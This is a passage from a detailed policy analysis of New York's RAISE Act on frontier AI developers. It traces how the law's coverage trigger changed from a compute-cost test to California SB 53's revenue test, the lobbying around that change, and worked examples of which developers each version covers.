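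A company that distilled a rival's model might not know whether the clause applied, because the RAISE Act, unlike the June version of SB 1047, did not require the original developer to share the figures needed to determine this.

### The sponsors' reasons

Bores set the threshold at $100 million to exclude start-ups, because critics had said that earlier legislation would cover them. He estimated that the bill covered fewer than ten companies, or "maybe" a few more. In a statement published by the New York State Senate on the bill's passage, Gounardes's office called the bill "targeted" at the most powerful models and said that it would not stifle innovation. The statement explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is $100 million.

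Bores also argued that, although most people in the field were acting responsibly, a company under pressure over its quarterly profits, or two months behind a rival, might skip a test that its own safety plan required. This concern is a reason to regulate companies in a commercial race, and it also explains the exemption for universities, where he saw no such pressure.

The bill exempted accredited colleges and universities only "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model could still have been covered for that business. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer, even if it had never trained a model. On a literal reading, this would have applied to a company that bought a model from an exempt university.

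The act's geographic test was deliberately broad. Bores said that offering a model in New York through an app store would be enough to bring its developer under the act, wherever the developer was based. MultiState concluded that the word "operating" would in effect create a national standard, because few developers would keep a major model out of New York.

Before the public saw these definitions, Bores sent a draft to five or six major AI laboratories, asked for their "red lines", and sent them another version around December 2024. He said he had incorporated probably 90% of their feedback. He did not identify the laboratories or link any definition to a request, so readers cannot tell from the printed bills which parts came from industry.

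### Objections before the vote

A coalition letter from May, the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), objected to exempting Empire AI, a university computing project. If large models are dangerous enough to regulate, a university's model is no safer than a company's. Bores's point about commercial pressure partly answers this objection. It explains why a university might be less likely to cut corners, but a thief could misuse a stolen university model just as easily. The exemption would have mattered only to a university with more than $100 million to spend on frontier models.

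The coalition also opposed fines based on a company's compute spending and headcount, which it said penalised "the very resources that drive AI research and development". The first prints, including the New York State Senate's, had set the maximum fine at 5% of the compute cost of the developer's frontier models, or 15% for later violations, and a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation. By 3 June, limits of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a $100 million model. The final prints dropped the employee provisions. The letter may not have caused the change to fixed limits, because Bores and Labenz were already discussing a $30 million maximum in their interview.

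Its broadest complaint was that the bill held the original developer responsible for what other people built with its model. The sponsors partly addressed this. Under the March text, a developer could be responsible for a harm if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for someone else to cause it. The New York State Senate's copy of the final Assembly print requires that those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The duties still fell on the developer rather than on the firms that used its model.

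Trade associations with much wider memberships tried to stop the bill in June. CCIA (2025) asked the Assembly's leaders to hold it without a vote. The Consumer Technology Association, which represented more than 1,200 companies, opposed it in a *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). If Bores's estimate was right, the bill could have covered only a few of those companies. After the vote, Mowshowitz wrote in *RTFB*, in response to a claim about 9,000 start-ups, that none of them would have to do anything. That is correct for any company that had spent less than $100 million on training compute.

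A high threshold is a weaker answer to objections from developers who build on covered companies' models. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, warned that the bill would "undermine New York's role as a major hub for AI innovation" because of its effect on frontier laboratories. Labenz had raised a similar worry with Bores, that a company such as Meta might stop publishing its models' weights because it cannot control what people do with them afterward. Small developers would then lose models that they build on.

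Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike and left each company to judge its own risks. He doubted that it would change anyone's behaviour, because no board would want its product to contribute to a hundred deaths. He said the legislature could amend the law if it began to shut down open-source development. Bores was therefore accepting that the bill might affect developers below the threshold, and relying on lawmakers to notice if it did.

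The bill lost few votes over these objections. Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, describes the Senate's vote as near-unanimous. Bores had already told the industry that the definition of a frontier model could still change after passage, through a chapter amendment. He said he would be "happy to swap that out" if companies and academics agreed on a better definition.

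## Why did New York replace its definition with California's?

New York adopted California's coverage trigger because Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, and the sponsors failed to restore the old trigger in negotiations. Her reasons are less certain. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that she gave no public explanation for the shift. In the statements that journalists and lawyers quoted, she praised a common standard with California but did not discuss whether to judge companies by revenue or by spending on compute.

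### Six months between passage and signing

The legislature passed the act on 12 June 2025 but did not send it to Hochul until 9 December. New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill (30 if the legislature is out of session), but sets no deadline for the legislature to deliver it. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, when the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can ask to hold it, usually until the governor requests it.

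The delay made the substitution possible by giving Hochul a statute to copy. In June 2025, SB 53 was still a bill with no revenue test. By October it was law, with a $500 million revenue threshold.

The delay also gave opponents six months to lobby her. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign. In a June memo quoted by City & State (2025), the network complained that the RAISE Act and other AI bills "go far beyond targeted oversight". By August, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

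Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October 2025 that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms that year, according to state records. The network had also spent more than $100,000 since June on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than 6 million times.

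Opponents' main claim about coverage was that the act would hurt start-ups. The network made this claim in Facebook advertisements that supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a milder version of it in June, calling the possible fines "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores replied that the act applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on compute for the final training runs of frontier models.

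Bores's reply was correct for almost every start-up, but a few spend that much before they have sales. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which observers believed was doing large training runs without revenue. If such a company trained a frontier model, New York's act as passed would have imposed every duty on it, while SB 53 imposes only the lighter duties until its revenue exceeds $500 million.

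The largest companies had no comparable interest in the trigger. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. But each earns far more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test could not have helped either company. The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto. The AI Alliance had objected to the bill's "outdated metrics". If it meant training compute, the later amendments did not address its objection, because they kept the compute threshold.

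The act's supporters included labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. On 12 December, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign the act "as passed". Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Signing the act unchanged would have kept the old trigger, but the parents were mainly defending the act's safety requirements.

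### The governor's proposal

On 9 December, the day the bill reached her, Hochul returned a marked-up copy to the legislature. She had crossed out the entire act and replaced it with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had read the document. Bloomberg Government then saw the proposal itself and described it similarly in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

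Lapowsky's sources pointed to two changes in coverage. Under Hochul's draft, the act's main provisions would not apply to developers that had built powerful models but did not yet earn much. The draft also omitted the distillation rule that Bores had added in response to DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook", one source said. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also lists requirements for future foreign models, such as DeepSeek's, among the losses.

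This overstates what the distillation rule would have achieved, because at DeepSeek's reported costs a company would have had to distil many models before the June act covered it. The revenue test probably matters more for foreign developers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that AI companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue. The June act would have imposed all its duties on a Chinese company that spent $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Hochul's draft would have imposed only the lighter ones if the company and its affiliates had less than $500 million in revenue.

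### What the sponsors won back

Negotiations began badly. One of Lapowsky's sources summarised the governor's message as "Take it or leave it", and City & State reports that legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much. Legislators had recovered several provisions by the time the governor signed the act on 19 December.

| | Passed in June | Hochul's draft of 9 December | Agreed text |
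|---|---|---|---|
| Company test for the full duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
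| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The sponsors also won a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge developers for its costs. Large frontier developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, a phrase missing from California's law. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest law in the country.

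These gains concern what companies must do and who supervises them, but Hochul's draft prevailed on which companies must comply with the full duties. City & State lists the compute-cost test among the major provisions the sponsors wanted and lost. Bores had been open to changing the definition of a frontier model even before passage, so he may have been more willing to give up the trigger than the 72-hour deadline. This is an inference from the outcome, because none of the reports describes which concessions the two sides exchanged.

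Both large and smaller frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours, although the Attorney General can seek a fine under the act only from a large one. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes incident reporting for "both big and small models", but the difference is in the size of the company, since every model covered must have used more than 10^26 operations.

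### The approval memo and the second bill

In a memo accompanying her signature, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* both quote this sentence. She then listed the agreed changes, including safety frameworks with standardised criteria, 72-hour incident reports and the new office. The quoted passages do not mention revenue, training cost or distillation.

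Her complaint about specificity applies more to the act's duties than to its trigger. The June act told developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and forbade them to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", without defining either phrase. WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had called "unreasonable risk" vague. The trigger, by contrast, consisted mostly of numbers. A developer might have struggled to calculate average cloud prices or to decide whether a distilled model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", but it knew which figures to compare.

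Reinvent Albany explains that approval memos sometimes omit the specifics of an agreement, so the full changes become public only when legislators introduce the second bill. This caused some confusion about which developers the RAISE Act covered. After the signing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* combined the old trigger of $100 million in compute spending with the new fines of $1 million and $3 million, but no version of the act contained both.

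Legislators introduced the Assembly's amending bill, A9449, on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate companion bill, S8828, two days later. The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). The Assembly passed it on 11 March and it went to Hochul on 20 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). She signed it a week later.

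### The old and new definitions

S8828 repeals the June article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
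| Training cost | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled versions of a frontier model | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Size of company | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | No test for the lighter duties; more than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates, for the full duties |
| When a company qualifies | After training a frontier model | On starting to train one |
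| Company that buys all rights to a frontier model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |

The amendment kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, though summaries often leave this out. Morrison Foerster contrasts a compute-based definition with a revenue-based one, which is accurate for the test that selects large developers. But a company's revenue matters only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which omits both the compute threshold and the lower tier.

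Cooley correctly reports that New York kept the compute threshold and dropped the training-cost and distillation tests. But it wrongly includes in the old company test a requirement to have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model, which the legislature had deleted before passage. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine also list an annual independent audit among the original duties. The version of the act that the New York State Senate published after the June amendments contains no audit requirement, so Hochul cannot have negotiated its removal.

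The amendment extended coverage to some companies and reduced the duties of others. For example, the June act would have exempted a company with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, because the model cost less than $100 million. Under the amended act, that company has the lighter duties. A second company with the same revenue that spent $250 million on its model would have had the full duties under the June act, but now has the lighter ones.

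New York also kept its June text's rule that a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", a rule that SB 53 lacks. New York could therefore argue that two companies that train a model together are a single frontier developer, even if neither passes 10^26 operations alone.

### Universities and Empire AI

The amended act still exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities, but now only at those "in New York state". It also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute by name, and does not limit that exemption to academic research.

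A private university in another state could therefore be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model and offered it in New York. Some such universities, particularly those with hospitals, take in more than $500 million a year. On a literal reading, a university with that much revenue would have the full duties from its first frontier model, even if it trained the model only for research. Public universities may be exempt because the act's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests the legislature did not mean to include government bodies.

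### Uniformity with California

Uniformity is the explanation with the most direct support in Hochul's own words. In the signing statement that Andrews quotes, she said that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", while the federal government lagged behind. A few days earlier, Julie Samuels, president of the trade association Tech:NYC, had told WSKG that copying California's law would create "a de facto national standard". After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

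OpenAI and Anthropic also told the *New York Times* that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy overall, according to Andrews. Their quoted remarks, like Tech:NYC's, are about uniform rules in general, not the revenue test.

Uniformity is a better reason to copy California's duties than to copy its trigger. Google, for example, benefits if it can write one safety framework for both states, but it would have been a large developer under either definition. An identical trigger mainly helps well-funded developers with little revenue, which would otherwise have had the full duties in New York and the lighter ones in California. It also means that New York's law covers few, if any, companies that California doesn't already regulate. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill.

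Hochul signed the final text even though it does not match California's on every point. Besides setting a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, New York requires large frontier developers to file ownership details and help pay for the new office. The law omits SB 53's whistleblower protections, probably because New York already has general ones, as Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest.

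Despite these differences, she may still have wanted uniformity, because her opening draft was almost identical to SB 53 and legislators negotiated many of the additions. But the differences show that she was willing to compromise on it. She gave way on the reporting deadline, so the same companies now face different rules in the two states, but she did not give way on the company test. Either she cared more about that test or the sponsors pressed her less hard on it.

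### A test that is easier to apply

A revenue test is easier to apply than the test it replaced because a company's accounts already contain the figure. Under the June act, a company would have had to estimate the market price of its compute and add up everything it had ever spent on frontier models. A regulator would have found that total hard to check.

This would have been a reasonable motive for the change, but it is an inference from the definitions. Hochul's closest remark was about specificity, which fits the duties better than the definitions. Practicality also does not explain why the revenue threshold is $500 million, or why New York measures revenue rather than, for instance, total spending on research and equipment.

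### Pressure from industry

Hochul's draft gave technology companies much of what they had requested. Axios reports that AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to make the act resemble SB 53. Dayen writes in *The American Prospect* that a Tech:NYC representative had recently told the *New York Times* the same. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the association wanted. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had sought a veto but did not get one.

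The more dramatic theory concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund it. In the week of Hochul's proposal, an affiliated group, Think Big, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent $118,350 that week, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

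"My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky. This is a guess based on timing. But the advertisements began only that week, and Hochul would have needed time to prepare a complete replacement for the act, although the super PAC had announced in November that it would target Bores. Its published complaints were also about a "patchwork" of state laws and lost innovation, not about whether to measure compute spending or revenue.

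Political donations are similarly weak evidence. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said opponents had spent "millions". The American Innovators Network's contracts and advertising and Think Big's first week of spending total about $470,000, but that excludes lobbying by Alphabet, Meta and the trade associations, so the sponsors could still be right. By February 2026, a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and a group backed by Anthropic was spending $450,000 to support him, according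 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Hochul and the legislature had already reached their agreement by then.

The statement that most closely connects lobbying to coverage came after the signing. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network's director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", the network's term for start-ups. Day did not say which amendments she meant, but the revenue test is an obvious candidate because it moves start-ups with expensive models and low revenue into the lower tier. Her statement shows that the network liked the result, but not that it asked for a revenue test.

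Phillips-Robins and Singer offer a more modest version of this explanation, that the change probably reflected a view that SB 53's approach was less vulnerable to "industry blowback". Companies already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so they would have found it harder to object to the same rules in New York. This is also an inference, but it explains why Hochul would copy the whole statute without a separate reason for each definition.

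### Trump's executive order

On 11 December 2025, two days after Hochul sent her draft, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The order provides for Department of Justice lawsuits, threatens states' federal broadband funding, and asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard. It did not itself cancel any state law, and Phillips-Robins and Singer think the administration can do little to block the RAISE Act without Congress.

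Hochul acknowledged that the order was part of her decision-making, according to WSKG. The station quotes remarks she made on 8 December, when Trump had announced the order but not yet signed it. She said it would be "devastating" if the federal government took away states' ability to protect their citizens. The prospect of an order may therefore have influenced her draft, but the order's final wording could not have.

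It is harder to tell how Trump's order influenced Hochul. Matching California's law would weaken the complaint that states were creating a patchwork, and a milder law might be less likely to attract a lawsuit. But SB 53 was not an obviously safe model, because a leaked draft of the order had named it as an example of a burdensome state law, although Trump removed the reference before signing. Hochul also presented her signature as a challenge to Washington, writing on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did. After the March signing, the law firm Davis Polk still thought it was unclear how federal policy would affect New York's law.

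## Which developers does each definition cover?

Replacing the training-cost test with a revenue test changed the duties of two kinds of developer. Start-ups that train expensive models before they have many customers moved from the full duties to the lighter ones. Companies with high revenue whose large models were cheap to train fell outside the older definitions but now have the full duties. The largest AI companies would probably have had the full duties under every version.

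The table is based on AGORA's copies of the California texts, the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the final print of New York's June act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for the amended act.

| Text | Test of the model | Test of the company for the full duties | Lighter tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | None | None |
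| SB 53, with the amendments of 16 July 2025 | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations | Own revenue above $100 million in the preceding year | None |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | All other developers of such models |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and a final run costing more than $100 million; or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | None |
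| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 as signed | Same as SB 53 as signed | Same as SB 53 as signed |

### Six invented developers

In the next table, "full" means all the duties that the text places on developers, although the duties themselves differ from text to text.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53, July | SB 53, signed | RAISE, passed | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Start-up with $50 million in revenue; 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Full | None | Lighter | Full | Lighter |
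| (b) Company with $2 billion in revenue; 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million | None | Full | Full | None | Full |
| (c) Laboratory with $30 million in revenue, part of a group with $80 billion; 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million | Full | None | Full | Full | Full |
| (d) Company with $50 billion in revenue that only licenses other developers' models | None | None | None | None | None |
| (e) Company whose only model is a $6 million distillation of a rival's frontier model | None | None | None | None | None |
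| (f) Laboratory whose revenue passes $500 million in July 2027, up from $300 million in all of 2026; 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Full | Full | Lighter, then full from January 2028 | Full | Lighter, then full from January 2028 |

The start-up (a) paid for its model with investors' money. Coverage under SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act depended on the cost of the training run, so both would have imposed every duty on the start-up. The July version of SB 53 would have exempted it completely because its revenue was below $100 million. Both final laws impose the lighter duties on it.

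By contrast, the $2 billion company (b) went from uncovered to covered. Its run cost less than $100 million, which put it outside both older definitions regardless of its revenue. At $80 million for 2 × 10^26 operations, the price is about $0.58 an hour on the illustrative chip used earlier for SB 1047, or $1.03 on the faster chip that Heim and Koessler's estimate implies. This example assumes that $80 million is the market price. If the company had spent only $80 million because it used its own chips, while chips rented for $2 an hour, SB 1047 would have valued the run at about $278 million on the illustrative chip and covered the company.

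New York's amendment removed the start-up from the class of developers with the full duties, but it also added developers such as the $2 billion company, which had no duties under the June act. Morrison Foerster's description of the amendment as one that "narrows the scope" of that class covers only the first change.

The laboratory with a giant parent (c) would have been exempt under the July version of SB 53, but has the full duties under the final laws because of the affiliate rule. The rule also covers affiliates other than parent companies. For example, if one investor controls both an AI laboratory and a supermarket chain, the chain's sales count towards the laboratory's $500 million revenue threshold.

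No version covers the company that only licenses models (d). Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's amended act the same way, saying that companies that merely use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Two older rules came closer to covering such companies, but both disappeared with the older triggers. One, in the June version of the RAISE Act, treated a company that acquired all the rights to a frontier model as its large developer, though an ordinary licence would not have been enough.

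SB 1047 also had separate rules for companies that ran large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 320,000 A100 chips at full speed. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its operator would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000. A cloud company that had never trained a model could have had duties under SB 1047, but it has none under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

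At $2 per chip-hour, the $6 million spent on the distilled model (e) pays for about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. The June version of the RAISE Act would have classified the model as a frontier model, but its developer had not spent the $100 million required to count as a large developer. SB 1047 extended some duties to copies of covered models, but a distilled model is a new, smaller model rather than a copy.

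The answer could differ if a laboratory that already has the full duties distils its own flagship. Under the June act, its safety protocol would have had to cover any distilled version that cost more than $5 million. Under the final laws, whether the flagship's compute counts may depend on the technique. If the laboratory trains a new small model on the flagship's answers, only the compute for the small model's own training seems to count. If it cuts the flagship down and retrains what is left, the result is arguably a modification of "a preceding foundation model", so the flagship's compute would count too.

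The growing laboratory (f) keeps the lighter duties for the rest of 2027, although it crossed the revenue threshold in July. On 1 January 2028 it needs a published safety framework that applies to all its frontier models, including those already released. It does not have to publish risk assessments for the 2027 models, because assessments are due only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

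Neither law includes a grace period. This laboratory has five months' warning, but one whose revenue for the year is very close to $500 million may not know on 1 January which tier it is in, because closing the year's books takes time. Even a short delay matters in New York, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing.

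A takeover could subject a laboratory to the full duties sooner than its own sales would, because the definition adds the revenue that a developer's affiliates had in the preceding year. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys the laboratory in March, the laboratory arguably has the full duties from March. The definition could also be read to require that the two companies were already affiliates during the preceding year, and neither law settles which reading is right.

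### DeepSeek's reported $6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known developer to report a low training cost for a capable model. According to Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, DeepSeek put the direct development costs of its V3 model at less than $6 million. They object that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model from which V3 learned by distillation. The original R1 paper gave no cost, but in the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put R1's training cost at about $294,000. Including it would add only about 5% to the V3 figure.

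Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, named a different teacher, OpenAI's o1. The June act's distillation clause applied only if the teacher had passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. The clause would not have applied with either teacher, because o1 had used too little compute by Bores's account and R1 had cost far too little by DeepSeek's own figure of $6 million. That figure was also not the cost as the June act defined it, since the act valued compute at average published prices in the United States, regardless of what DeepSeek paid.

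Still, none of the five definitions would have covered DeepSeek based on V3. On the illustrative figures, DeepSeek could have got 10^26 operations for $6 million only if chips cost less than nine cents an hour. Adding R1's reported cost would hardly change this, and none of the definitions clearly adds a teacher model's training to its student's. The June act limited the cost test to the final training run, and SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model.

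The change of trigger would matter more if a developer as frugal as DeepSeek trained a much larger model. At $0.70 a chip-hour, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost it about $58 million. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have exempted it because of their cost tests. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover it, with the lighter duties if its revenue is low. Dropping the cost test therefore makes New York's law more likely to cover a low-cost Chinese developer that passes 10^26 operations, even though the state also dropped its distillation rule.

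### Counting compute near the threshold

Like DeepSeek's figure, any developer's total depends on which work it includes. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned runs, the creation of training data and the training of teacher models. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches. In their view, those exclusions would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

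They make an exception for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. If that work counted, a developer near the threshold could avoid regulation by doing less of it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such exception and count "any subsequent fine-tuning".

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning that improves the model's abilities, and 0.6 × 10^25 for safety training. It also uses 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 on a run it abandons.

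| Way of counting | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and all later training, a narrow reading of SB 53 | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, without safety training | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Everything except safety training, as Casper and colleagues propose | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

Under the narrow reading of SB 53, safety training alone makes this company a frontier developer. Exempting safety training would remove the incentive to do less of it, but would also give developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to give an auditable justification for each exemption, as part of an itemised report on how they calculated their compute total. None of the five texts requires such a report.

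They also recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, so that exceeding either is enough. One reason is that human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. SB 1047's dollar figure was only the compute multiplied by a market price, so even with an "or", it would not have counted a developer's spending of $500 million on human-written data.

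The final laws have no cost test, which removes a useful cross-check. A developer that buys training data generated by another company's model has invoices showing the price, but may not know how much compute the seller used.

### Counting revenue near the threshold

Revenue is easier to count, but a company close to the $500 million threshold can still have more than one defensible figure. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act refer to "annual gross revenues" without defining the term. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud platform that keeps 20%. The laboratory has the full duties if it records $600 million as revenue, but only the lighter ones if it records the $480 million it receives.

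Outsiders may also misread a company's announcements. Young AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a laboratory's monthly sales rise steadily from $10 million in January to $50 million in December, it can announce $600 million. But the law counts revenue for the calendar year, which is about $360 million in this example.

Public companies publish audited accounts, so anyone can check whether their revenue exceeds $500 million. Private companies usually don't publish such accounts. If a private laboratory has a large outside investor, anyone checking would also need to know whether that investor controls it, which may depend on a confidential shareholders' agreement.

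### Which real companies are covered

Anthropic in effect declared that SB 53 covers it when it published a compliance framework for the law in 2025, because the law requires a framework only from large frontier developers. Whether other companies are covered has to be inferred.

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $500 million in revenue? | Likely tier under the final laws |
|---|---|---|---|
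| Anthropic | Yes, judging by its compliance framework | Yes | Full duties |
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Yes | Full duties |
| Alphabet (Google) and Meta | Very likely | Yes | Full duties |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Depends on the models they train themselves | Yes | Full duties or none |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Apparently not | Lighter duties or none |
| DeepSeek, judged by V3 alone | No | Makes no difference below the compute threshold | None |

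Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. That is a safe conclusion, but it is the journalist's own. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company.

Selling access to other developers' models does not make Amazon or Microsoft a frontier developer, but either company would have the full duties starting with its own first frontier model. Safe Superintelligence is the real company most like hypothetical start-up (a), if it has trained a large enough model.

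In June 2024, the Assembly committee that analysed SB 1047 put the most advanced models at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in both laws. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the largest run would reach about 3.2 × 10^26 by December 2026. A developer one year behind the leader would then be at 8 × 10^25 and outside both laws. This extrapolation is too rough to classify any particular company, because doubling the starting figure would put that developer over the threshold.

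If computing has become cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, $100 million now buys about 1.6 × 10^26 operations on the illustrative chip. SB 1047 would then have exempted a model trained with between 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, while the final laws cover it because they dropped the cost test. A developer in that range is perhaps six months to a year behind the leader, so the change probably matters most for the companies just behind the largest ones.

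Outsiders have little chance of identifying those companies. A frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, but it does not have to include the model's training compute. A developer that concludes its training compute is below 10^26 operations does not have to tell anyone or show its calculation. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and anonymize their annual incident summaries.

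The older cost test was no easier for outsiders to check. They could look up cloud prices, but would still need to know how many chip-hours the training run took. For private developers, the new trigger therefore replaced one confidential figure with another. The change mainly helped outsiders check public companies. Once they know that a public company has trained a frontier model, they can use its published accounts to determine its tier.

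### New York's registration portal

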